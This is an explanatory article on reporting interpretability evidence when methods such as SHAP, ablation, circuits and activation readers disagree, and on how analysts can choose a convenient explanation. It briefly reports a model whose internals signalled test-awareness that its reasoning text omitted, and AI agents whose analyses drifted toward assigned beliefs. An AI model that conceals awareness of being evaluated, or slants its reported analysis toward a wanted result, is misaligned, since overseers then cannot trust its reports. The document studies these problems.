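# Reporting interpretability evidence when methods conflict

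## Why methods give different explanations of the same behaviour

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model produced a particular output. These models are neural networks, which perform very large numbers of calculations using values set during training, so even the engineers who built one cannot find the reason for an output by reading its code. Researchers have developed many interpretability methods, which are procedures that offer an explanation of an output based on the model's inputs, its internals, or the reasoning text it writes before it answers.

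People now base decisions on explanations of how models behave. Developers use them to audit a model before release, and investigators may use them after an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer as well as writing text) has done damage. But two sound methods often give different explanations of the same output, which leaves whoever writes the report free to pick the one that suits them.

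Besides the method, an analyst chooses the settings, the data, the score to explain and the case to compare against. A complete set of these choices is a specification. Two or more defensible specifications conflict when they support incompatible statements about the same behaviour.

### The kinds of method a report may cite

Feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or a table column, a number for how much it contributed to the output. This contribution is measured against a baseline, a reference input such as a blank prompt or an average case. LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are among the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are calculated by hand in the invented case below.

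In ablation, analysts remove or replace part of the input or the model and record how the output changes. They have to substitute something for the missing part, which can be zeros, an average, or the value that the same part takes on another prompt.

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers credit with a given behaviour. They usually find it by ablating connections between components and keeping the ones whose removal changes the output. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) judge a circuit by its faithfulness (whether it reproduces the model's output on its own), completeness (whether it contains every path that matters) and sparsity (how small it is).

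Activation readers turn a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers called activations, into labels or text. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a weighted sum of learned directions. A person or another model then names each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with the newer natural-language autoencoder, which doesn't need a dictionary of named directions. In the design that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), one language model describes the activation in English, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards an accurate rebuild. The descriptions can get details wrong. For example, for a passage about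 a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

Reading the model's reasoning text is the easiest method because it needs no access to the internals, but the text can leave things out. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the autoencoder's descriptions suggested the model had registered that it was being tested, while its own text gave no sign of this. They had no ground truth, so they checked that the signal appeared more often on test transcripts than in real use and weakened when they made the tests more realistic.

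### An invented case: the deleted log file

In this invented example, an AI agent running on a company's server deletes a log file that the company later needs. Its prompt contained two sentences that each asked for cleanup, as well as a warning that the disk was full. Suppose analysts can compute a score for the agent's tendency to delete the file. The score increases by 10 if the prompt contains one or both cleanup sentences, and by 4 if it contains the warning. The full prompt therefore scores 14, and an empty prompt scores 0.

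Nobody has such a rule for a real agent. Here it guarantees that any disagreement between methods cannot come from ignorance about the model.

Ablation removes one item at a time from the full prompt. Removing the first cleanup sentence leaves the score at 14, an effect of 0, because the second sentence still supplies the 10. Removing only the second has the same result. Removing the disk-full warning lowers the score to 10, an effect of 4. An analyst who uses only ablation would therefore report the warning as the main cause of the deletion and the cleanup sentences as irrelevant.

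Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Applied to a prompt, the procedure starts from the baseline and adds the items one by one, noting how much the score rises as each arrives. It repeats this for every possible order. An item's Shapley value is its average rise over all the orders. Three items can arrive in six orders:

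| Order of arrival | First cleanup sentence | Second cleanup sentence | Disk-full warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, second, warning | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| first, warning, second | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| second, first, warning | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| second, warning, first | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| warning, first, second | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| warning, second, first | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Whichever cleanup sentence arrives earlier collects the whole 10, and each arrives earlier in half the orders. The general formula gives the same result without listing orders. For an item *i* among *n* items, with *v(S)* the score when only the items in the set *S* are present,

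$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

For the first cleanup sentence, the sum covers four sets: the empty set (weight 1/3, rise 10), the second cleanup sentence alone (weight 1/6, rise 0), the warning alone (weight 1/6, rise 10), and the second cleanup sentence with the warning (weight 1/3, rise 0). The total is 10/3 + 10/6 = 5.

Shapley values rank the two cleanup sentences above the warning, but removal ranks the warning above both, so the top-ranked cause differs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, explains that removing one item is a Shapley estimate that uses only the combination with everything else present. Shapley values add up to the full difference between the score and the baseline score, which is 14 here. This property is called completeness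 in the attribution literature (a different thing from the completeness of a circuit). Removal effects lack this property, and here they add up to 4.

Suppose the company includes the second cleanup sentence in every prompt as part of its standing instructions, and the analysts now compare against an ordinary prompt instead of an empty one. Removing an item now means returning it to its baseline state, so the second cleanup sentence always stays in the prompt. The baseline score is 10, which leaves only 4 points to explain. The first cleanup sentence adds nothing in any order because the second is already there, and the second adds nothing because it is part of the baseline. The warning adds 4 in every order, so the Shapley values are 0 for each cleanup sentence and 4 for the warning.

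| Procedure | Baseline | First cleanup sentence | Second cleanup sentence | Disk-full warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item from the full prompt | empty | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Add one item to the baseline | empty | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Shapley values | empty | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley values | contains the second cleanup sentence | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The second row of the table shows what happens when the analyst starts from the empty prompt and never adds more than one item. The same asymmetry appears in work inside networks. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider a component that fires if A or B is active. Corrupting only A or only B has no effect, because the other still activates the component, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the output back. The two cleanup sentences form the same kind of "or". For a component that needs both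 A and B, the pattern reverses. Chen and colleagues show more generally that interventions that corrupt a working run cannot recover all the branches of an "or" in a circuit, and most methods for finding circuits work by corrupting.

All four rows are correct. An operator who wants to know which single line to cut from the full prompt should use the first. The third is more useful for dividing responsibility among the people who wrote the three lines, and a company asking what was unusual about this prompt should use the fourth. It would be a mistake to label any one of them "cause of the deletion" without stating the comparison behind it.

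### Three kinds of conflict

The methods in the log-file case conflict because they measure different things. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement among attribution methods is of this sort, and that differences in quality between methods are not the main source. They trained a network on simulated data where they knew how each input affected the outcome. One input had an average of 2 and raised the outcome by 1 for every unit. The correct value for this input depends on what a method measures. Methods that report the slope give about 1. Methods that measure the input's contribution against a baseline of zero give 2 on average. Methods that use the average case as the baseline give 0 on average, and also give 0 for an individual whose value is exactly 2.

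*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) shows the same thing inside a language model. Yavuz gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked out the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. That is good evidence by the usual standard, but the margin barely moved when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions (a procedure called resampling).

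The results differ because these neurons hardly vary from one question to the next. Their typical deviation was 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing removes a steady signal that the answer depends on, while resampling replaces that signal with a near copy. An analyst with only the zeroing result might wrongly conclude that the neurons store the capital of France, and one with only the resampling result might wrongly conclude that they play no part. The experiment is small, although ablating the group of neurons Yavuz had already chosen still cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. In Yavuz's second study, which used a larger model of the same family and questions that need two steps of reasoning, zeroing and resampling the neurons selected by zeroing did about equal damage. Whether the two ablations conflict depends on the neurons, and an analyst has to run both to find out.

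A conflict can also arise because one method is unstable. It may give different answers to the same question when it is run again, or when a setting changes that nobody has a good reason to fix at one value. Circuit discovery has this problem, which Chen and colleagues trace to the "or" structure. When two paths are redundant, the search can succeed with only one of them and may keep a different one each time.

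*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) documents the second kind of instability. The study used models trained to have a known quirk and tested how well several methods could detect it at different layers, the successive stages of a network's computation. On a 16-layer model, tools that answer questions about activations worked at both layer 7 and layer 14, but their performance often differed greatly between the two, with no pattern in which layer was better. Steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction and observes the output, worked considerably better in the middle of the network for one quirk and better in later layers for another. The logit lens converts activations directly into probabilities for the next word. Its signal at layer 7 was almost always indistinguishable from noise, so an analyst who used it only there would have reported that there was nothing to find, but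 at layers 14 and 15 the signal was often clear.

Most reports will make claims about the model, not about one layer. The choice of layer is then a nuisance setting, and variation between layer 7 and layer 14 counts against the method. If a report claims only that "the quirk is detectable at layer 14", results from the two layers answer different questions, and the variation does not count against the method.

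It can also be hard to tell from published work whether an explanation is wrong or only holds on the task it came from. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports a re-test on 150 passages of general text, in which the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from work on one narrow task, and it may have been accurate there or never quite right.

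In the remaining kind of conflict, several explanations fit the evidence equally well, even though the methods may be stable and measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues describe a network with two identical paths to the same output. A circuit containing either path alone reproduces the behaviour, and researchers who prefer small circuits have a reason to leave the other path out. Two teams could therefore publish circuits that do not overlap but both pass the test of faithfulness.

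Yavuz measured how common this is. The second study used questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question about the main character often shifted the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. Among the questions whose answer the full group could flip, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for a second and 7 of 8 for a third. In those cases, either subset could be correctly reported as producing the shift. Yavuz judged these flips by the model's preference between the two answers and did not check the generated text for the separate subsets. Alternatives seemed to be more common where the model was less sure of its answer, a pattern that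 Yavuz labels exploratory.

The log-file case has this problem too. The first cleanup sentence was enough to produce the 10 points, and so was the second. Further computation can't determine which explanation to prefer, but a report can state both.

### Checking that two methods measure the same quantity

Telling these situations apart matters because they call for different work. More computation may cure an unstable method and will do nothing for two methods that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for attribution methods, to run before anyone describes two of them as disagreeing:

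1. Verify that both methods explain the same single output number, and that they divide the input into the same units (words with words, sentences with sentences).
2. Compare the baselines, and compare what each method means by an absent feature. One method may swap the feature for a reference value regardless of everything else, while another fills the gap with values that are plausible given the features that remain.
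3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the two methods match on all of this.

Many conflicts will end at the second step. The conflict between the two Shapley rows of the log-file table does, because their baselines differ. The conflict between Yavuz's zeroing and resampling would too, because the value that replaces a neuron plays the same role as a baseline, although the survey doesn't cover research on network internals. A comparison between an activation reader and the model's reasoning text will often fail at the first step, because the reader describes the model's state at a single point in the text, while the reasoning text gives reasons for a whole decision.

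The original pair of methods in the log-file case shows a gap in the protocol. Removal and Shapley values explain the same score, over the same three items, against the same empty baseline, with the same meaning of absence, and neither has any approximation error. Taken literally, the four steps would therefore make the difference between 0, 0, 4 and 5, 5, 4 a substantive disagreement, although the two methods compute different things. Removal uses a single combination of items for each score, while Shapley values average over all combinations. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey do ask that methods share a path and a distribution of perturbations, and their ten-item reporting checklist covers how a method samples combinations. In the second step, analysts should also compare which combinations of present and absent parts each method uses and how it weights them.

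Sarpong and Commey go too far when they also conclude that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the choice of settings and provides no information about the model. The gap between 0 and 5 for each cleanup sentence exists because the sentences are redundant, which is a fact about the agent. The gap between zeroing and resampling led Yavuz to discover that the neurons were nearly constant. A difference between two methods is informative once somebody has worked out why they differ. Until then, it doesn't support any conclusion about the model, or the conclusion that one of the methods is broken.

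### How practitioners chose between conflicting attributions

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which made the problem widely known, began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. For most of them, disagreement meant that the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

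The researchers then measured disagreement among six attribution methods on four datasets. (The 2022 preprint lists eight predictive models, and the version that Krishna and colleagues published in 2024 lists six.) One of their measures, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top *k* features that two methods share. In the log-file case, removal and Shapley values score 0 when *k* = 1. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same rank.

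How much the methods disagreed depended heavily on the data. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Integrated Gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, which both scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. These classifiers were small by present standards, and the figures do not carry over to language-model agents. If Koenen and Wright are right, much of the disagreement also arose because the methods were measuring different things.

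In one study, 25 participants from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of the comparisons. When asked which they would rely on, they chose a SHAP variant in 66.7% of disagreements and Gradient×Input in 7.0%. They gave three main reasons. In 33% of cases, the participant thought one method was better in general, because of its theory or because its paper was more recent. In 32%, one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, and in 23%, the participant considered LIME and SHAP the right tools for tabular data.

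Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolved such conflicts in their own work. Their most quoted figure, that 86% used an arbitrary rule of thumb or did not know what to do, is based on the 14 people who said they had met the problem. Seven had a personal rule, five had no way of resolving it, and two suggested a measure of how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, but the reasons participants gave are still worrying, especially the appeal to intuition, which favours whichever explanation confirms what the analyst already believed. Better tools have been slow to arrive. In October 2026, *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual system for comparing explanations, still cited the lack of streamlined ways to understand such differences as a reason for building one.

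### What the impossibility theorem proves

Some of Krishna's participants preferred Integrated Gradients for its rigour, citing its axioms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about methods that are complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear if its values for a sum of two models are the sums of its values for each. For moderately rich classes of model, a condition that neural networks easily meet, any such method can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses it to infer how the model behaves near the input. Secondary accounts often misstate this result.

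A toy example with one input shows why. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 3 at the actual input, and keeps rising beyond it. In the second, the output also starts at 0, but it rises to 5 and is falling when it reaches 3 at the actual input. A complete method must give the input a value of 3 in both models, so a reader can't tell from that value whether a slightly larger input would raise the output, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

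The result shows only that complete and linear methods *can* fail for some models in the class; they may do well on others. It also assumes that inputs take more than a few values, so it does not cover the log-file case, where each item is either present or absent. Nor does it prove that methods must disagree. It shows that Integrated Gradients and SHAP have certain desirable properties, and that having them exposes the methods to the failure. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no method can have all of these properties together, which would make disagreement unavoidable. A separate, more recent theorem comes closer to their description. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a core argument checked by the proof assistant Lean, that when inputs carry overlapping information, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable.

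The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that two complete and linear methods may agree on every number and still both be uninformative about what the model would have done if the input had been slightly different. In the toy example, both methods would give 3. Their agreement is therefore not enough to show that either one is informative about such changes.

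## How choosing a method after seeing the results misleads

In the log-file case, a company might prefer to blame a full disk rather than the people who wrote the prompt. It could run all four procedures and report only one of the two that give both cleanup sentences a score of 0, without writing anything false. This is selective method choice, which means reporting only the method or setting whose result suits the reporter, on purpose or not. If the analysts try enough methods, they may also find one that attributes the behavior to something that had no effect on it.

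### Twenty chances to be wrong

Change the invented case so that the disk-full warning had no effect on the agent, and suppose that each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly naming it as the main cause. The chance that 20 independent analyses all avoid this mistake is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. The chance that at least one of them makes it is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

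If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five analyses, 40% with ten, and 64% with twenty. A company that runs twenty analyses and reports only the one it likes therefore has a 64% risk of error, while its readers see only the 5% error rate of a single analysis.

The search also weakens the evidence when the warning really was the cause. Suppose a single analysis names the warning 50% of the time if it was the main cause and 5% of the time if it had no effect. If analysts run only one analysis, a result that names the warning is ten times as likely if the warning was the cause as if it had no effect. If they run 20 independent analyses, at least one will almost certainly name the warning if it was the cause, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will name it even if it had no effect. Finding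 such a result is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the warning was the cause, which is close to no evidence.

Analyses of the same model are usually correlated, which lowers the risk. Suppose that each analysis names the warning when a normally distributed score passes a threshold, and that every pair of scores is equally correlated. The 64% then falls to about 50% at a correlation of 0.2, 34% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, all 20 analyses give the same result, so the risk is 5%. Psychologists get similar figures for p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is statistically significant. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, put the risk at 34% for ten outcome measures with a correlation of 0.2. In simulations for *Big little lies* (2023), Stefan and Schönbrodt found a risk of roughly 40% for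 ten uncorrelated measures and less for correlated ones, and larger samples did not lower the risk. However, when correlated methods agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

The 5% comes from significance testing, where researchers set the error rate themselves. Most interpretability methods have no known error rate, and convenient answers may be much easier to find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that defensible settings for circuit discovery on a small language model most often credited a behaviour to one of two circuits. Of the specifications that gave an answer, 41% identified a broad circuit in the early layers and 28% a small one in the late layers. A researcher who wanted the late-layer answer would have about an 81% chance of getting it at least once in five random draws from those specifications.

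### Stopping at the first plausible answer

Selective reporting is usually unintentional. An analyst who expects the warning to be the cause gets a strange answer from the first method, suspects a bug or a bad baseline, fixes it and tries again. The analyst stops when the output makes sense and remembers the earlier runs as failed attempts. With a limit of 20 independent tries, the chance of ending on the false cause is 64%, the same as if the analyst had run all 20 and knowingly hidden 19, because stopping early doesn't change whether a wrong answer turns up. Analysts who end on the false cause will have run about nine analyses on average. Ulrich and Miller model a researcher who does this with up to eight studies, and find a 34% risk of a false positive.

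Stefan and Schönbrodt stress that people who choose a method after seeing the results may not be aware of it, since there is usually more than one reasonable analysis and an analyst can find sincere arguments for the one that worked. Choosing by intuition, as some participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues did, has the same effect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) repeats a warning from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken that the problem arises even when nobody is consciously looking for a particular result, because there are so many defensible choices. Even an analyst who runs only one analysis has in effect used several baselines if they would have picked a different one had the data looked different.

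In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou used AI agents as analysts so that they could record the whole process. Each agent received a dataset, a question, a short statement of belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but was not asked for a particular result. It fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. When the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents with opposite beliefs got almost identical results in the first round. Their results diverged in later rounds, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. At one point, two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and added controls. The final gap between the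 two sides' reported results was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

Other agents have been harder to influence. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested two agents by explicitly telling them to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The first agent mainly changed the verdict it drew from its estimates. So a belief or an instruction can bias an analysis, but the size of the effect varies a lot with the set-up.

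*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents find hidden behaviours in other models. Agents that received transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, relied on them instead of exploring independently, and missed behaviours that agents without the transcripts would normally find.

### Reasons to choose on purpose

Some people also have reasons to pick an explanation deliberately. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) consider how the provider of an explanation, such as a bank that has refused a loan, could exploit disagreement between methods. The provider could switch methods, change the settings, or rerun a method that has a random component until it gives a convenient answer. The provider leaves the model and data alone, and all the explanations are technically correct. They distinguish this from tampering, where the provider poisons the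 training data or alters a biased model so that LIME and SHAP don't reveal the bias.

Sometimes the choice of a single setting is enough to mislead. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. DiCE, a tool that generates such explanations, accepts a list of the features it may change. If the provider leaves gender off the list, DiCE's explanations will never show that gender mattered.

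Tampering leaves an altered model or dataset for an investigator to find. If a provider instead chooses which results to report after seeing them, every sentence in the report may be true, and the omitted results are what would expose the choice.

Goethals and colleagues group the motives under liability, beliefs and profit. A lender may want to hide discrimination, and the maker of a self-driving car may prefer an explanation that blames human error for a crash. A campaigner might stress only the factors that support stricter immigration rules. An employer could give unwanted applicants advice they can't act on. To sell advertising for Python courses, a recruitment site could tell applicants that they lack Python skills. Goethals and colleagues present these as scenarios and give no figures on how often they occur. They also note that several explanations are useful when everyone wants the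 same thing, for example when a company's own data scientists are debugging a model.

In the log-file case, several people would have a motive to choose a method by its result. Whoever wrote the first cleanup sentence or the company's standing instructions would prefer either of the two procedures that score that sentence at 0. The person responsible for disk space would prefer Shapley values with an empty baseline, which put both cleanup sentences above the warning.

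### Searching for a model with the wanted explanation

A provider who can also choose the model has even more freedom. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) kept SHAP as the explanation method and searched for accurate models that would give a desired explanation. They trained a standard reference model on each of 23 public tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but whose top three features did not include the reference model's most important one. A provider could defend such a model on its accuracy alone.

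In the simpler version, the researchers ran an off-the-shelf tool that builds and compares models automatically. It searched for an hour per dataset and optimised only for accuracy, and the researchers looked at the explanations afterwards. For about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models demoted the top feature. For about another third, almost all of them did, so an analyst could get the explanation they wanted without trying. An effect could also change direction. In heart disease data, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

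The other version searched for accuracy and the wanted explanation together. It succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes on 14 of those. In a longer test, the researchers tried for 12 hours to reduce the importance of each dataset's top four features, 92 in all. They found no defensible model for 20 of these. The other 72 are not successes in the same sense, because the test measured how far a feature's importance could fall without setting a threshold for success.

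A feature is easy to demote when it is redundant. If two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either one without losing accuracy. Sharma and colleagues say that if all the features were independent, nobody could manipulate the SHAP values without making the model less accurate. The two cleanup sentences in the log-file case are redundant in a similar way, but the investigator has to explain the particular agent that deleted the file and can't swap it for another. X-hacking is a danger mainly before deployment, or when analysts use a model to draw conclusions about the world.

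Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a score for this danger, which they call explanation hackability. They take all the models whose performance is within a set tolerance of the best one. For each feature, they calculate the share of these models that rank it among their top *k* features, and then subtract the largest share from 1:

$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_{f}\ \frac{\text{near-best models with feature } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all near-best models}}$$

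If the most widely shared feature is in the top *k* of only 40% of the models, the score is 0.6. Woźnica and colleagues compared two automated tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. With a small tolerance, AutoGluon scored close to 0 on most datasets, while H2O scored much higher and varied more. Both tools' scores rose as the tolerance widened, but the gap remained. The researchers read this as a structural difference between the tools. However, memory problems forced them to limit H2O to 20 models, and they did not measure feature importance in the same way for every type of model.

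The score is also a limited safeguard, because a score of 0 requires only that all the models share one important feature. If every model had income in its top three but only half had gender there, the score would be 0, and a lender could still choose a model whose explanation leaves gender out. This contradicts the claim by Woźnica and colleagues that at a score of 0 nobody can manipulate the explanation without losing performance. Anyone worried about a particular feature should look at the share for that feature.

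### When an explanation counts as cherry-picked

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional loan application. Bob's model turns down Alice, who asks why. He tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't mention that he also found she would have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he prefers explanations with fewer changes, and by that rule he should have given Alice the one about gender.

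Their definition of cherry-picking starts with a list of every explanation that the models and methods under consideration produce for the case. A rule such as "fewest changes" then ranks them, with a fixed way of breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first. The definition doesn't mention intent, so a careless provider can cherry-pick too.

It does assume that the provider chose the rule before seeing the explanations, and a second example shows what happens otherwise. A woman aged 30 with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job is refused a loan, and the lender finds five changes that would each have reversed the decision:

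| Change that would have reversed the decision | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

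If the lender chooses the explanation with the fewest changes, it has to report one that involves gender. But suppose the lender looks at the list first and then announces a different rule, which is to choose the explanation with the smallest overall distance from the applicant, measured with all features on a common scale. This is a standard measure, and it ranks the third explanation, which doesn't mention gender, first by a margin of 0.019. The lender can then claim to have followed the stated rule exactly. Hinns and colleagues call this trick omittance, because the lender omits the rule that guided its choice.

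### How much an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then asked whether an outside auditor could catch a provider who avoids sensitive features, given three levels of access.

With full procedural access, the auditor has the model, the code, the stated ranking rule and the random seeds (starting numbers that make a random process repeatable). The researchers used a standard census dataset and had their provider generate ten explanations per person with DiCE, while secretly avoiding any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, the auditor reran the code and found better explanations than some of those reported. When the provider claimed to rank by fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy for the first ten people, because the reported explanations tied with the best available. The provider had reported a worse explanation than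 the rule required for eight of the first 100 people. If 8% of cases show such a discrepancy, an audit of ten random cases will miss the problem 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

Even with full access, a reviewer can't verify that the provider disclosed everything. If the provider chose the rule afterwards to fit the reported explanations, rerunning the code will confirm them. It is easy to find a rule that fits the explanation for a single applicant, but harder to find one that fits hundreds.

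An auditor with partial access lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself. For this case, the researchers tested whether cherry-picking lowers the quality of the explanations enough for an auditor to notice. They compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. The restricted run did better in 25 pairs, with fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, and a narrower search sometimes finds a simpler one. Changing the seeds often made more difference than cherry-picking did, so an auditor could not detect cherry-picking from the quality scores.

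An auditor could use a simpler test and count how often the sensitive features appear. If an honest run would mention gender for only 2% of people, independently of one another, the chance of 500 explanations never mentioning it is below 1 in 20,000. Hinns and colleagues compared only quality scores, so their results do not rule out this test.

For an auditor who sees only the explanations, the evidence is a proof rather than an experiment. If the provider might have used any model, method and ranking rule, any explanation could have ranked first, and the auditor can't show otherwise. But if the provider claims to use a simple type of model and the explanations imply a pattern that no such model could produce, the auditor knows the claim is false.

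### Whether rules on procedure work better than detection

Hinns and colleagues conclude from these results that regulators should rely more on reproducibility, shared standards and limits on procedure than on detection afterwards. The case against detection is strong when the auditor has only a finished report. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' 160 reports passed a review by another AI system. Human experts checked 40 of them, and for 78% of those 40, a majority of the reviewers found no major error, although the agents had reached opposing conclusions.

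Hinns and colleagues did not test the rules they recommend. Some of the rules would clearly help. If the lender in the example had to register a ranking rule before generating any explanations, it could no longer choose a convenient one afterwards. But someone would have to verify that the registration came first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released language model at any time, so a researcher can find the result they want and then register the plan that produces it. Reproducibility doesn't solve this either, because a setting chosen for its result will usually give the same result again.

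A shared standard stops providers from choosing the ranking rule, but a single explanation can still leave out something important. If regulators had required every lender to rank by distance, the third explanation in the table would be the right one to report, and the applicant still wouldn't learn that gender mattered. Disclosing all five explanations would at least let the applicant see the part that gender played.

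Selective reporting is also more practical to detect when the alternative analyses are on record. Miao and colleagues built a collection of 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, at a cost of about $100, and located each of the human teams' reported analyses within it. Of the teams' results, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5% of the collection, compared with the 5% expected if their results had been typical. Among the teams' statistically significant results the figure was 40%, compared with 16.7% for the agents' significant results. Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar check for X-hacking, in which a reviewer builds many plausible models and sees whether the reported explanation is unusual among them.

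These checks find only extreme results. A test for outliers would not flag an analyst who reported Mahale's late-layer answer, because 28% of the specifications support it. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one Hinns and colleagues draw. Auditors can't rely on reading the final report, and the most useful rules are probably those that leave a record someone can check. No one has tested whether such rules would reduce cherry-picking by real providers.

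### What is known about real providers

All these experiments show what a provider *could* do. Researchers took the role of the dishonest provider, mostly with small models and tables of data, and Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking in practice. The results can't be used to estimate how many companies select their explanations, or how often AI developers do so when reporting on language models.

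Selective reporting is better documented among scientists. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite a survey on questionable research practices in which more than 60% of respondents admitted to reporting only some of the outcomes they had measured. They also cite an analysis that found 46.8% of medical reviews had made a major change to their outcomes after submitting a protocol. Companies face different pressures, but these figures suggest that selective reporting is not rare where it is easy to do.

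Some of the most direct evidence about companies comes from American lenders, who must give applicants specific and accurate reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report from the US consumer finance regulator, describes examinations of car-loan companies whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The examiners found that the companies had not done enough to ensure they selected the reasons properly, and had never validated that their selection process gave accurate results. The examiners told them to test and validate their methods. The regulator did not report that any lender had chosen reasons to hide something, but a lender that has never checked how it selects reasons would struggle to prove that it had not done this.

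## Writing the plan before the results are seen

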